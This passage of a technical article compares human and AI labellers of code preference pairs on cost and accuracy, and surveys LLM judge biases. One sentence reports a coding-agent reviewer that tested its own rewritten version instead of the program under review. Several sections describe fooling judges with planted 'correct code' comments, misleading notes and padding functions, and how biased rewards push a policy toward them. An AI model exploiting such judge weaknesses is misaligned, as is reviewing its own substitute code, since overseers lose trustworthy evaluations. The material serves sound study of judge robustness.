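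A long agent run costs much more to judge. Suppose two runs on the same task have 100,000 tokens each, and the judge reads both and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Doing this twice, once in each order, costs $1.35 with the fast version. Three developers who each needed an hour to compare the runs would cost $180. The hour is a guess, but even at ten minutes each they would cost $30, still far more than the judge.

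With agents, producing the runs can cost more than judging them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost per task of $0.44 for Composer 2.5 in fast mode and $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting, so a pair of runs costs $0.88 to $8.28 before anyone compares them. These averages depend heavily on the tasks, and the post on DEV Community puts Opus 4.7 at about $11 per task. A judge that explores the project and runs tests is itself an agent, so judging may cost about as much as another run.

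### The cost of a usable label

The price of a vote understates the price of a label, because projects also pay for preparation, checks and pairs that they later discard. A simple formula for the cost per usable label is

$$C = \frac{F/N + k\,(1+q)\,c}{u}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs sent for labelling and *F* is the cost of set-up work, such as writing instructions and testing recruits. Each pair gets *k* votes at a cost of *c* each, including any platform fee. Quality control adds a fraction *q* to the cost of the votes, and *u* is the share of pairs that get a usable label.

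Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and kept six after a qualification test of 50 comments. Prolific's fee added a third to the wages. An early pilot with a single question produced so little agreement that the researchers split the task into two simpler questions. Their published figures don't include this kind of design work.

CodePrefBench shows that *u* can be below one half. To measure general preference, Liu and colleagues had a model write eight programs for each of 309 tasks and paired the two that differed most. Developers chose the program they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw a tie. Only 145 tasks produced a pair without conflicting choices, so *u* was about 0.47.

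Combining that share with $60 an hour and a fee of one third gives *c* = $10.40 for 7.8 minutes of work. Suppose also that set-up costs $10,000, quality control adds 10% and the project labels 10,000 pairs. Then

$$C = \frac{1 + 3 \times 1.1 \times 10.40}{0.47} \approx 75$$

A usable label costs about $75, more than three times the $23.40 for the developers' time alone. A project that accepted majority votes would discard fewer pairs. With *u* at 0.9, the cost would fall to $39, but some labels would be decided by two votes to one.

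The same formula splits the cost very differently for a labelling model. Suppose the developers first check the model against 500 pairs labelled by people at $23.40 each, which costs $11,700. They then run 10,000 pairs in both orders for 3 cents a pair and keep the 80% in which the model picks the same program both times. Each usable label costs $1.50, nearly all of which pays for the human labels used in the check. At a million pairs, the cost falls to about 5 cents. The cost of a human label falls only from $75 to about $73 at that scale, because every pair needs new votes.

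OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues point out. NVIDIA, by contrast, could release its human labels for commercial use.

### Paying once or at every step

A project buys a set of preference labels once and can train any number of reward models on it. Wang and colleagues trained one on their general, science and code labels, using the equivalent of 24 hours on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Reinforcement learning with that reward model took the equivalent of 900 hours on the same kind of machine. Each step used 64 prompts with four responses each, and the best policy came after 430 steps, so the reward model had scored about 110,000 responses by then.

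With direct RLAIF, the labelling model would have to judge each of those responses. At 1,900 input tokens and 500 output tokens per response, the fast version of Composer 2.5 would cost about $1,450 for the whole run, the same as having three developers label each of about 60 pairs. If one person spent 7.8 minutes judging each response, the work would take 14,300 hours and cost about $860,000.

Judging has to be paid for again with every new training run, including runs that fail. Wang and colleagues tried more than one learning rate, and one of their runs collapsed around step 140, after about 36,000 responses. Judging also costs more when the judge has more text to read. If each of the 110,000 responses were an agent run of 100,000 tokens, and the judge wrote 5,000 tokens about it, judging would cost about $41,000. Scoring several possible actions at every step of an agent run would cost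 even more.

Training a smaller judge can make this recurring cost mostly one-off. Liu and colleagues' classifier is 1,200 times cheaper per judgement than Llama-3.1-405B. Training a judge to reason before it answers takes more compute. Wang and colleagues used 2,074 machine-hours to train one, compared with 24 for the ordinary reward model on the same labels, and the reasoning judge also has to write out its reasoning for every response it scores.

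Labels become outdated, as reward models do. Wang and colleagues criticise older datasets because the replies came from models that were weak by 2025 standards, and the replies in their own dataset, HelpSteer3, came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Anyone who wants human labels for a new generation of models has to pay again.

### Feedback from people using the product

Programmers judge an AI coding tool's output for free when they accept, ignore or edit a suggestion, or complain about it. Cursor has trained two models on this behaviour.

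The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, though it doesn't show a suggestion for each one. Every two seconds, it receives about as many requests as there are code pairs in HelpSteer3. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrast Tab's online training with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paid labels.

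Accepting or rejecting one suggestion gives no comparison between two programs, so Cursor uses it directly as a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Under a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for later suggestions elsewhere in the code. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies about the same number of accepted suggestions and fewer unwanted ones.

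These labels are cheap but crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method, which records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to answer a message produces the same label as one who has spotted a bug. Programmers also decide quickly when they accept code, so someone could accept program A for `chunk` and discover a week later that it loses data.

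Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent, so users react to larger pieces of work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. In a comparison between versions on real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor says that the training signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

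A company can avoid paying for labels by using feedback from its users, but it needs a popular product, a system for recording what users do, and the ability to release new models several times a day. Users are among those harmed when a new version is worse. Feedback may also become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return only every few hours. They also expect each response to be more informative, because the user will be judging finished work.

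Users can supply ordinary preference labels too. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better, and the person who asked the question is often well placed to judge. But nobody checks whether that person read both answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect careless users of chatbots in general, which would also work for code. The two answers come from models of different strength, and the chance that a user chooses the stronger model's answer is

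$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where μ is how often an attentive user would choose it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 52% of the time, η is only 0.1, and the company can drop that user's labels.

The method needs a long record for each user. Chance could easily produce the difference between 52% and 70% after 10 choices, but would be unlikely to after 100. The simplest version also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a programmer whose questions suit the weaker model would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar questions to reduce this problem. To estimate μ, they propose having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs, so the company has to pay for some labels before it can use the free ones.

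## How often each kind of label is right

Labels for the correctness, speed and security of code can be checked with tests, counts of processor instructions and security scanners. For taste, accuracy means predicting the choices of people who often disagree with each other.

### Developers and the models of 2024

CodePrefBench, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues timed developers, has 1,364 pairs of programs. In 660 of them, one program is a correct solution written by a person and the other is a model's attempt that failed a test. In another 352, both programs work but one needs fewer processor instructions. In another 207, one program was flagged by a security scanner and the other is GPT-4o's repaired version, which the scanner passed. The last 145 measure general preference, and the correct label is the choice of three developers who did not contradict each other.

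For correctness, speed and security, the human label is the majority view of three developers, who could also call a pair equal. A tie counts as half right, since a coin toss would settle it correctly half the time. Taking those half-points out again shows how often the developers were right when they did choose:

| Quality | Developers' score | Pairs left undecided | Right when they chose | Best model of 2024 |
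|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 18.8% | 93% | 68.9% |
| Speed | 74.9% | 10.6% | 78% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 87% | 99.5% |

The security score looks like guesswork, but the developers rarely picked the wrong program. They called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, which earned them 37.0 points, and they picked the safer program in another 22.7%:

$$22.7\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 73.9\% \approx 59.7\%$$

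The annotators picked the less secure program in only about 3% of pairs. None reported low confidence in their security labels, so they seem to have missed the flaws without realizing it, probably because they lacked specialist knowledge. A project with similar results would have to pay for nearly four pairs to get one usable security label.

Llama-3.1-405B was the best model at correctness in these now dated results, but it still trailed the developers by 16 points, and models of up to 12 billion parameters did little better than chance. On speed and security, the best model was Mistral Large 2, which beat the developers even when the pairs they left undecided are excluded. The security pairs probably suit a language model well because they contain only flaws that a scanner already recognises, so a score of 99.5% is not evidence that a model can find flaws that scanners miss. *Themis* (2026),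 a newer benchmark, adds memory use and readability to these three qualities and covers eight programming languages.

### Newer judges and correctness

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 AI judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming contest problems. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one, and the judge had to pick the right one by reading both. The answers came from strong models, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. Judges that do not reason at length before answering scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82.1%. It scored 84.9% on repairs to faulty programs, 82.0% on new programs and 79.5% on test cases, where it had to decide which of two tests had the right expected output.

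Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 62% and 69% on the pairs that Jiang and colleagues class as hard, partly because they defined a hard pair as one that few of the top judges got right. The drop in scores on code from a stronger model is better evidence of difficulty. Jiang and colleagues took five attempts at each problem and checked whether the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 81.9% of cases with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 42.5% with programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging its own work does not fully explain the drop, since Claude 4 Sonnet also fell from 73.5% to 44.3% on the same two sets. Judges' accuracy may also fall during training as the policy improves.

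Judges did worse when they scored programs one at a time from 1 to 5, and about half of the pairs tied. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, for example, ranked 46.1% of pairs correctly and 7.3% wrongly, and tied on the other 46.6%. Counting each tie as half correct, its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when it saw both programs together. Weighting each score by its probability, as Lee and colleagues did for direct RLAIF, would break many of the ties, though not always in favour of the right program.

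No developers took the CodeJudgeBench test, so it can't show whether models judge code as well as developers do. A more recent study, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), tested six small, current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The models read short Python and Java programs one at a time and decided whether each met its written requirement. They accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones.

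These error rates can be converted to the scale that Liu and colleagues used. Suppose a judge reads the two programs of a pair separately, and the pair is a tie if both get the same verdict. With half credit for ties, its expected score is 1 minus the average of its two error rates:

$$1 - \frac{0.106 + 0.010}{2} \approx 0.94$$

The three-developer majority scored 0.849. The models' true score may be higher still. Farrag checked programs the models had rejected against their requirements and found that many labelled "correct" had real defects that the benchmarks' tests had missed, such as failing on numbers too large for the program to handle. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 3.7% of correct programs, which gives a score of nearly 0.98. That score may be slightly too high, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

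The comparison is indirect. Farrag's buggy programs contain planted faults, which may be easier to find than the mistakes models make themselves. Many of the programs have also been public for years, so the correct versions may have been in the models' training data. Still, both tests draw heavily on the same two collections of short Python problems, and the gap is large. Current models are very probably more accurate than a majority vote of three generalist developers on short, self-contained functions.

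Newer models are also much better judges of code than earlier ones. Farrag repeated a study by Jin and Chen in which five models rejected an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag's six newer models rejected 14.9% of the same programs under the same scoring.

### Where judges still fail

The average rate of wrong rejections covers large differences between models. In Farrag's test, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of the correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected only 1.9%. The rate also depends on the prompt. When Farrag asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the average rose from 10.6% to 16.0%. With that prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%.

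Models that review hardware designs also err mainly by being too strict. Farrag summarises a benchmark in which twelve current models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A judge that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs, but its verdicts don't show which of two programs is better.

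Judges make the opposite error on code that has to fit into a larger project. *DevBench* (2026) compares a judge's scores with human ratings of code completions. The most common disagreement was over code that looked plausible but had a subtle logical fault, such as a loop that stopped one step early or a reference to the wrong variable. The human annotators spotted the fault from the surrounding code, while the judge, which could not run anything, scored the completion too high. Program A, which loses the last group, has a fault of this kind.

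Judges are also poor at recognising packages that do not exist. For *Delulu* (2026), a model took real pieces of code and wrote versions containing invented names, and a judge had to accept the real version and reject the invented one. The best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, got both right for 56% to 90% of samples, depending on the kind of invention. Every judge scored below 56% on imports, the lines that load outside packages. Nobody had yet run the code to confirm the labels, so some of these failures may be errors in the labels. Trying to install a package would show whether it exists, but the text of an import line does not, so a judge that has never come across the package can only guess.

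A judge that can run code does not always use that ability well. Farrag had a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 short Python programs. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. In 168 of its runs, it replaced the program under review with its own corrected version and ran only that, which cannot show that the original was broken.

### How far people agree on taste

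When the standard is human preference, the first thing to measure is how much people agree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for three existing sets of ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Nine computer science students who rated the readability of 124 short pieces of Java had an alpha of only 0.23. People agreed more about text that describes code, with an alpha between 0.50 and 0.75 for code summaries and 0.57 for how well a commit message describes a change. Even so, all six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of the commit messages.

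A model is easy to overrate when people disagree, because their median score smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person's. On readability, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine students, who had 0.23 with each other. When He and colleagues instead compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' alpha rose to 0.40. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, reached only 0.17 to 0.19. Two systems that combine several judgements from a smaller model scored 0.46 and 0.52 on readability, about as well as a student, but fell well short of people on commit messages.

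Looking only at disputed items can also make a model's advantage over human raters seem larger than it is. On summaries to which three raters had given three different scores for content, human agreement was close to zero, and GPT-4-turbo appeared far better than people. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to pick the disputed summaries, that person had about the same lead. The other two raters look bad on these summaries because the summaries were selected for those raters' disagreement. The selection doesn't put a third rater, human or machine, at the same disadvantage.

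Students rating old code may judge it differently from programmers choosing code for their own work. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, against users' real choices between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers. The best judge for each task matched the user's choice on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers. These figures overstate agreement because they exclude every pair on which the judge's choice changed when the order was reversed.

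Human annotators did not always predict the user's choice either. Their majority view matched it on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. Mittal and colleagues had only 30 examples for this comparison, so the margin of error is around 15 points and the human lead on chat could easily be due to chance. An outsider doesn't know what the user was trying to do or how the rest of the project works. For edits, a labeller that agreed with the user two thirds of the time might already be about as good as another programmer.

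Judges generally predict people's preferences about code better when they can see the program's output. *BigCodeArena* compared judges with 4,700 human votes, with and without execution results, including screenshots of web pages. One model, InternVL3-78B, did worse with the results, dropping from 57.3% to 46.8%.

### Four matters of taste

Users' choices between two programs mix taste with correctness, because one of the programs may be broken. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate taste in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one of four ways: the amount of commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into functions), readability or computational complexity. Complexity overlaps with speed, which can be measured, but a programmer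 may reasonably prefer a slower program that is simpler.

Mokhova and colleagues hired 73 experts with computer science degrees and experience in software engineering. Each had to judge eight test pairs without a mistake, on questions such as which program had more comments. Three experts then rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

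The researchers measured disagreement differently for people and for models. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the experts' ratings of a pair and ℓ is the model's, the two scores are

$$a_{\text{experts}} = \frac{|h_1-h_2|+|h_1-h_3|+|h_2-h_3|}{3}, \qquad a_{\text{model}} = \left|\,\ell - \frac{h_1+h_2+h_3}{3}\right|$$

The overall score, *D*, is the average disagreement over all pairs. One pair in the dataset has two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with many. The experts rated it 5, 1 and 1. These ratings differ by 4, 4 and 0, so the experts' disagreement is the average, 2.67. A model that answered 3 has a disagreement of only 0.67, its distance from the experts' mean of 2.33. A model can therefore get a low score by staying close to the middle when the experts are split, so its *D* isn't directly comparable with theirs.

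The experts' *D* was 1.74 overall. It was lowest for readability, at 1.49, and highest for commenting, at 1.93. Two people who picked whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by an average of 1.94, so one expert's rating of a program's comments was almost no help in predicting another's. The experts may still have answered carefully, because people with firm but opposite tastes would produce the same figure.

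Mokhova and colleagues had five models rate the same pairs. They also compared how often the models and the experts used each rating, with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the models chose between two programs, then chose again with the order swapped:

| Labeller | Disagreement *D* | Divergence from experts' distribution | Same program chosen after swap |
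|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.74 (with each other) | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.85 | 0.12 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.25 | 0.39 | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.54 | 0.57 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.89 | 0.72 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls GPT-5, had by far the closest distribution of ratings to the human experts', with a divergence of only 0.04 on readability. Yet its ratings of individual pairs were further from the experts' average than those of three of the other models. This is possible because the distribution depends only on how often each rating occurs, not on which pair received it. Suppose the experts rate one pair 0 and another 5, and a model rates them 5 and 0. The two distributions are identical, even though the model is as wrong as it can be on both pairs.

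Mokhova and colleagues read 20 of the complexity pairs on which GPT-5 mini disagreed with at least one expert. The model's judgments sometimes relied on assumptions that were not in the problem, or on something other than complexity. In one case it strongly preferred a brute-force program, which becomes impractically slow as the input grows, partly because the program also returned the items it had selected. A programmer could defend that choice, and some of the experts also considered factors other than complexity, such as comments.

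A low *D* can mislead as well. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the lowest *D* of the five models on readability, 1.02, but its ranking of the pairs had almost no correlation with the experts' ranking (0.02). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher *D* on readability, but its ranking correlated better with the experts', at 0.32. Its correlation over all four axes was 0.45, which was the highest of any model but still only moderate.

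The models did worse on a test that swapped the order of the two programs. A model that chose by coin toss would pick the same program both times in half of the cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. Three of the 13 models tested never did, because they always chose by position. The models' choices between programs also conflicted with their choices between descriptions of those programs. When GPT-5 mini first chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between the matching programs, its two choices agreed only 25% of the time. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent. Until someone repeats the test with newer models, a model's preference between two working programs is weak evidence of what programmers would prefer, especially if the programs were shown in only one order.

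### Which labeller to use for which quality

For judging whether short functions are correct, a good current model is likely to be more accurate and much cheaper than three generalist developers. Neither is a safe choice for contest problems, code that depends on unfamiliar packages, or changes inside a large project. In those cases, a good test is more useful than having another person or model read the code.

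In 2024, models were already better than generalist developers at judging code for speed and common security flaws, mainly because they noticed differences that the developers missed. If the code can run, measuring its speed is better still. CodePrefBench provides no evidence that either models or generalists can reliably judge security flaws that scanners do not recognise, so a specialist is the more sensible choice for those.

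Human labels on matters of taste are right by definition, but only for the people who gave them. Three strangers' votes on code comments predict poorly what a particular team wants, and a model's vote is no better. A project that cares about its own team's taste should ask that team and, when members disagree, record the split as a soft label.

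## Biases passed on by the labelling model

Two labelling models with the same accuracy can have very different effects on training, depending on the kind of mistakes they make. Random mistakes largely cancel out over a large dataset, but when the mistakes favour some feature of the code, such as comments, the policy learns to produce that feature.

### How a bias reaches the policy

Suppose an unbiased judge would score program B 0.6 higher than program A in the Bradley–Terry model because B is correct. A would win 35 comparisons in 100. If the real judge adds 1.0 to the score of any program with comments or a description, and A has a description while B has neither, A leads by 0.4 and wins 60 comparisons in 100.

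The reward model is trained on the labels without the reasons behind them. Comments occur in every kind of program, while few programs have a bug that drops the last group. The dataset therefore holds far more evidence that commented programs are preferred than evidence about any particular bug, and the reward model will probably reward comments even in programs that the judge never labelled. Reinforcement learning then amplifies differences in reward. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes both programs equally often, the best policy for the unbiased scores writes B exp(0.6/0.1), or about 400, times as often as A. With the bonus for comments, the best policy writes A exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, times as often as B.

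Random errors work differently. Let *p* be the chance that a judge would choose B if it made no random errors, and ε the chance that it gives the opposite answer by accident. B then wins with probability

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With *p* at 0.65 and ε at 0.2, B wins 59% of the time. The errors weaken the preference, but B stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. With 100 labels the margin of error is about 10 points, so A could still come out ahead by chance. With 10,000 labels it is about 1 point. Extra labels don't correct the bias of the judge that favours comments; they only give a more precise estimate of the 40% of the time that B wins. In practice, the labels are spread over thousands of pairs that differ in similar ways, and the same averaging happens across those pairs.

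### Position

A judge's preference for the first or second response is a consistent error, but it need not reach the policy. The reward model scores each response separately, without information about which one the judge saw first. If a project randomises the order within each pair, position bias helps good and bad programs equally often and acts like a random error. The bias becomes a problem when order correlates with another property of the responses. For example, if a pipeline always shows a draft first and its revision second, a judge that favours the second position will train the reward model to score revisions higher.

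Small judges can have a strong position bias, and its direction varies. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran three judges on the pairs from CodeJudgeBench. When Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was asked to pick the correct one of two unit tests, it was right 62.4% of the time if the correct test came first and 38.0% if it came second. It therefore picked the first test about 62% of the time whether or not that test was correct, and its average accuracy was about 50%. Qwen3-4B favoured the second test on the same task, with an accuracy of 58.4% when the correct test came first and 71.1% when it came second. Zhao and colleagues also report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, so its two figures may cover different pairs.

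Larger models do better on the simplest test, in which a judge compares two identical answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave this test to five judges from 2024 and 2025 and let them choose either answer or call a tie. The shares of choices for the first and second answers differed by at most 0.04. But identical answers are easy to recognise as a tie. On 400 real pairs of chat answers, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points, so order, or chance variation between runs, still decided a fair number of verdicts. The judges that Mokhova and colleagues tested on pairs of programs were even less consistent.

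Swapping the order of the answers is the usual remedy, but it had mixed results in Soumik's tests. Agreement with human votes on the chat answers rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points because conflicting verdicts became ties, which always count as wrong there. This loss matters less for a preference dataset because a project can leave out tied pairs, which costs money but doesn't train the policy on wrong labels.

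Swapping cannot remove a bias towards something in the response itself. Program A keeps its description in both positions.

### Length and formatting

Soumik measured length bias with 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The padding raised the average length from 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. To measure formatting bias, Soumik used 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text, and gave the judges each of these pairs in both orders. In the table, a score of +1 means the judge always preferred the longer or the Markdown version, −1 means it always preferred the other, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

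| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown, all questions | Markdown, coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | +0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | +0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The judges that favoured padded answers could still detect when length was useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

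A preference for Markdown would not be a bias if people shared it, so Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four judges and 53% for GPT-4o. With only 60 human choices, the margin of error is around 13 points, so the most biased judges clearly favour Markdown more than people do, but the least biased may not. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The study has no separate human figure for coding questions, where layout may help readers more, and each coding score is based on only 20 comparisons.

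Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of the bias remained. Soumik then combined reasoning, a list of criteria and order swapping, which raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain in the study. But Claude's formatting score rose to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing a labelling model, because a judge can agree with people more often while its remaining errors become more one-sided.

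A project can remove much of the formatting by extracting the programs from the replies before the judge compares them. Length is harder to remove, because programs can be padded too. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested padding in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* by inserting functions that the program never calls. Adding eight such functions raised the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. Adding only one had no consistent effect across judges and languages.

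### Comments, names and notes

In the same study, Moon and colleagues tested the effect of comments directly. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong human solution to each problem. They replaced all existing comments with a single comment, "correct code", at the top of each program, then asked judges whether the program was correct.

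The table gives the results for Python. The last two columns convert them into expected scores on pairs, using the same method as for Farrag's results earlier. In this method, the judge reads a correct and an incorrect program separately, and a tie earns half a point.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, no comment | Wrong programs accepted, with comment | Pair score, no comments | Pair score, comment on wrong program only |
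|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 49% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 48% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 35% | 72% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 42% | 66% | 54% |

If both programs had the comment, the pair scores would be between 70% and 74%, close to their starting values. The comment does the most harm when a judge compares a faulty program that has it with a correct program that doesn't.

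Real code rarely has comments claiming that it is correct, but it often has comments that are out of date. When Moon and colleagues added comments describing the wrong task, the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. Larger models were no less affected. These comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also became more lenient when random strings of two or more letters replaced meaningful variable names, even though such names make a program harder for people to read. Longer strings made it more lenient still. Single random letters made it stricter, so a judge with this bias might mark down program B for calling its inputs `s` and `n`.

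Information outside the code can also change a judge's choice. When Zhao and colleagues attached notes describing the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the "confident" program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Notes affected a GPT judge less. Its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 89.2% when a note presented the correct program as a refined revision, and fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note credited the correct unit test to a well-known model. A labelling prompt should therefore leave out who wrote each program and which one is the revision.

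Removing comments is simple, and Liu and colleagues did so by default when they trained and tested their CodeFavor models. Putting comments back into the test programs lowered accuracy on correctness by 6.2 points for the Mistral 7B model and 3.9 points for a model based on Mistral Nemo. Accuracy on speed and security changed by less than 2 points for both models.

Training on commented programs did more lasting damage. It reduced average accuracy over correctness, speed and security from 75.7% to 70.4% for the Mistral Nemo model and from 73.5% to 69.1% for the Mistral 7B model. Removing the comments from the test programs before the models labelled them did not undo the damage, and average accuracy fell further, to 69.1% and 67.9%. The damage varied by criterion, as the Mistral 7B model became slightly better at judging correctness while its accuracy on security fell from 91.8% to 79.2%.

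Even with comments removed, a judge can respond to names, unused functions and layout, and it may still miss the bug in program A. The labels also no longer reflect the documentation. A project that wants well-documented code can have the judge assess correctness with the comments removed, then assess the comments in a separate comparison.

Another possible remedy is to have the judge write test cases before it gives its verdict. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. It reduced the average shift that the biases caused in verdicts on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy without added bias from 71.6% to 66.8%. The comment "correct code" still raised the share of wrong programs the judge accepted by 6.7 points.

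### A model's own output

Self-preference, a labelling model's tendency to favour its own output, could affect RLAIF whenever the model compares its programs with somebody else's or decides whether its own draft needs revision. A model with this bias would sometimes reject good human code in favour of worse code like its own.

CodeFavor offers some evidence about training, though it is weaker than it first appears. Its preference models did worse when one model both drafted and criticised the code. Their average accuracy fell by a relative 9.4% when the 8B model filled both roles and by 2.5% when the 70B model did. Liu and colleagues link this result to self-preference, because a model approved more drafts when it was criticising its own.

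Differences in ability between the models could also explain both comparisons. The 8B model is a weaker critic than the 70B model, so it should miss more faults in any model's code. The 70B model approved 21.6% of its own drafts and 17.9% of the 8B model's, but its own drafts were presumably better. Accuracy on correctness hardly changed, at 59.8% with two models, 58.9% with the 8B model alone and 60.7% with the 70B model alone. The losses were mainly in speed and security. A cleaner test would have several critics of similar strength review the same drafts and check whether each is more lenient towards its own.

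### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model that learned from it, even when it has never seen that model's answers before. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small "student" models on the answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. Let *W_ij* be the share of comparisons that the student of model *i* wins when model *j* is the judge. The leakage score for models *i* and *j* is

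$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-M_i}{M_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-M_j}{M_j}\right), \qquad M_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad M_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other model is, *M* is 50% and the score is 20%. For students based on Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini had an average score of 23.6% over two benchmarks of general questions. This corresponds to a student winning roughly 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other model.

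When Li and colleagues trained a new student on an earlier student's answers, the original teachers still favoured the new student, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the experiment. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge came from another series by the same company.

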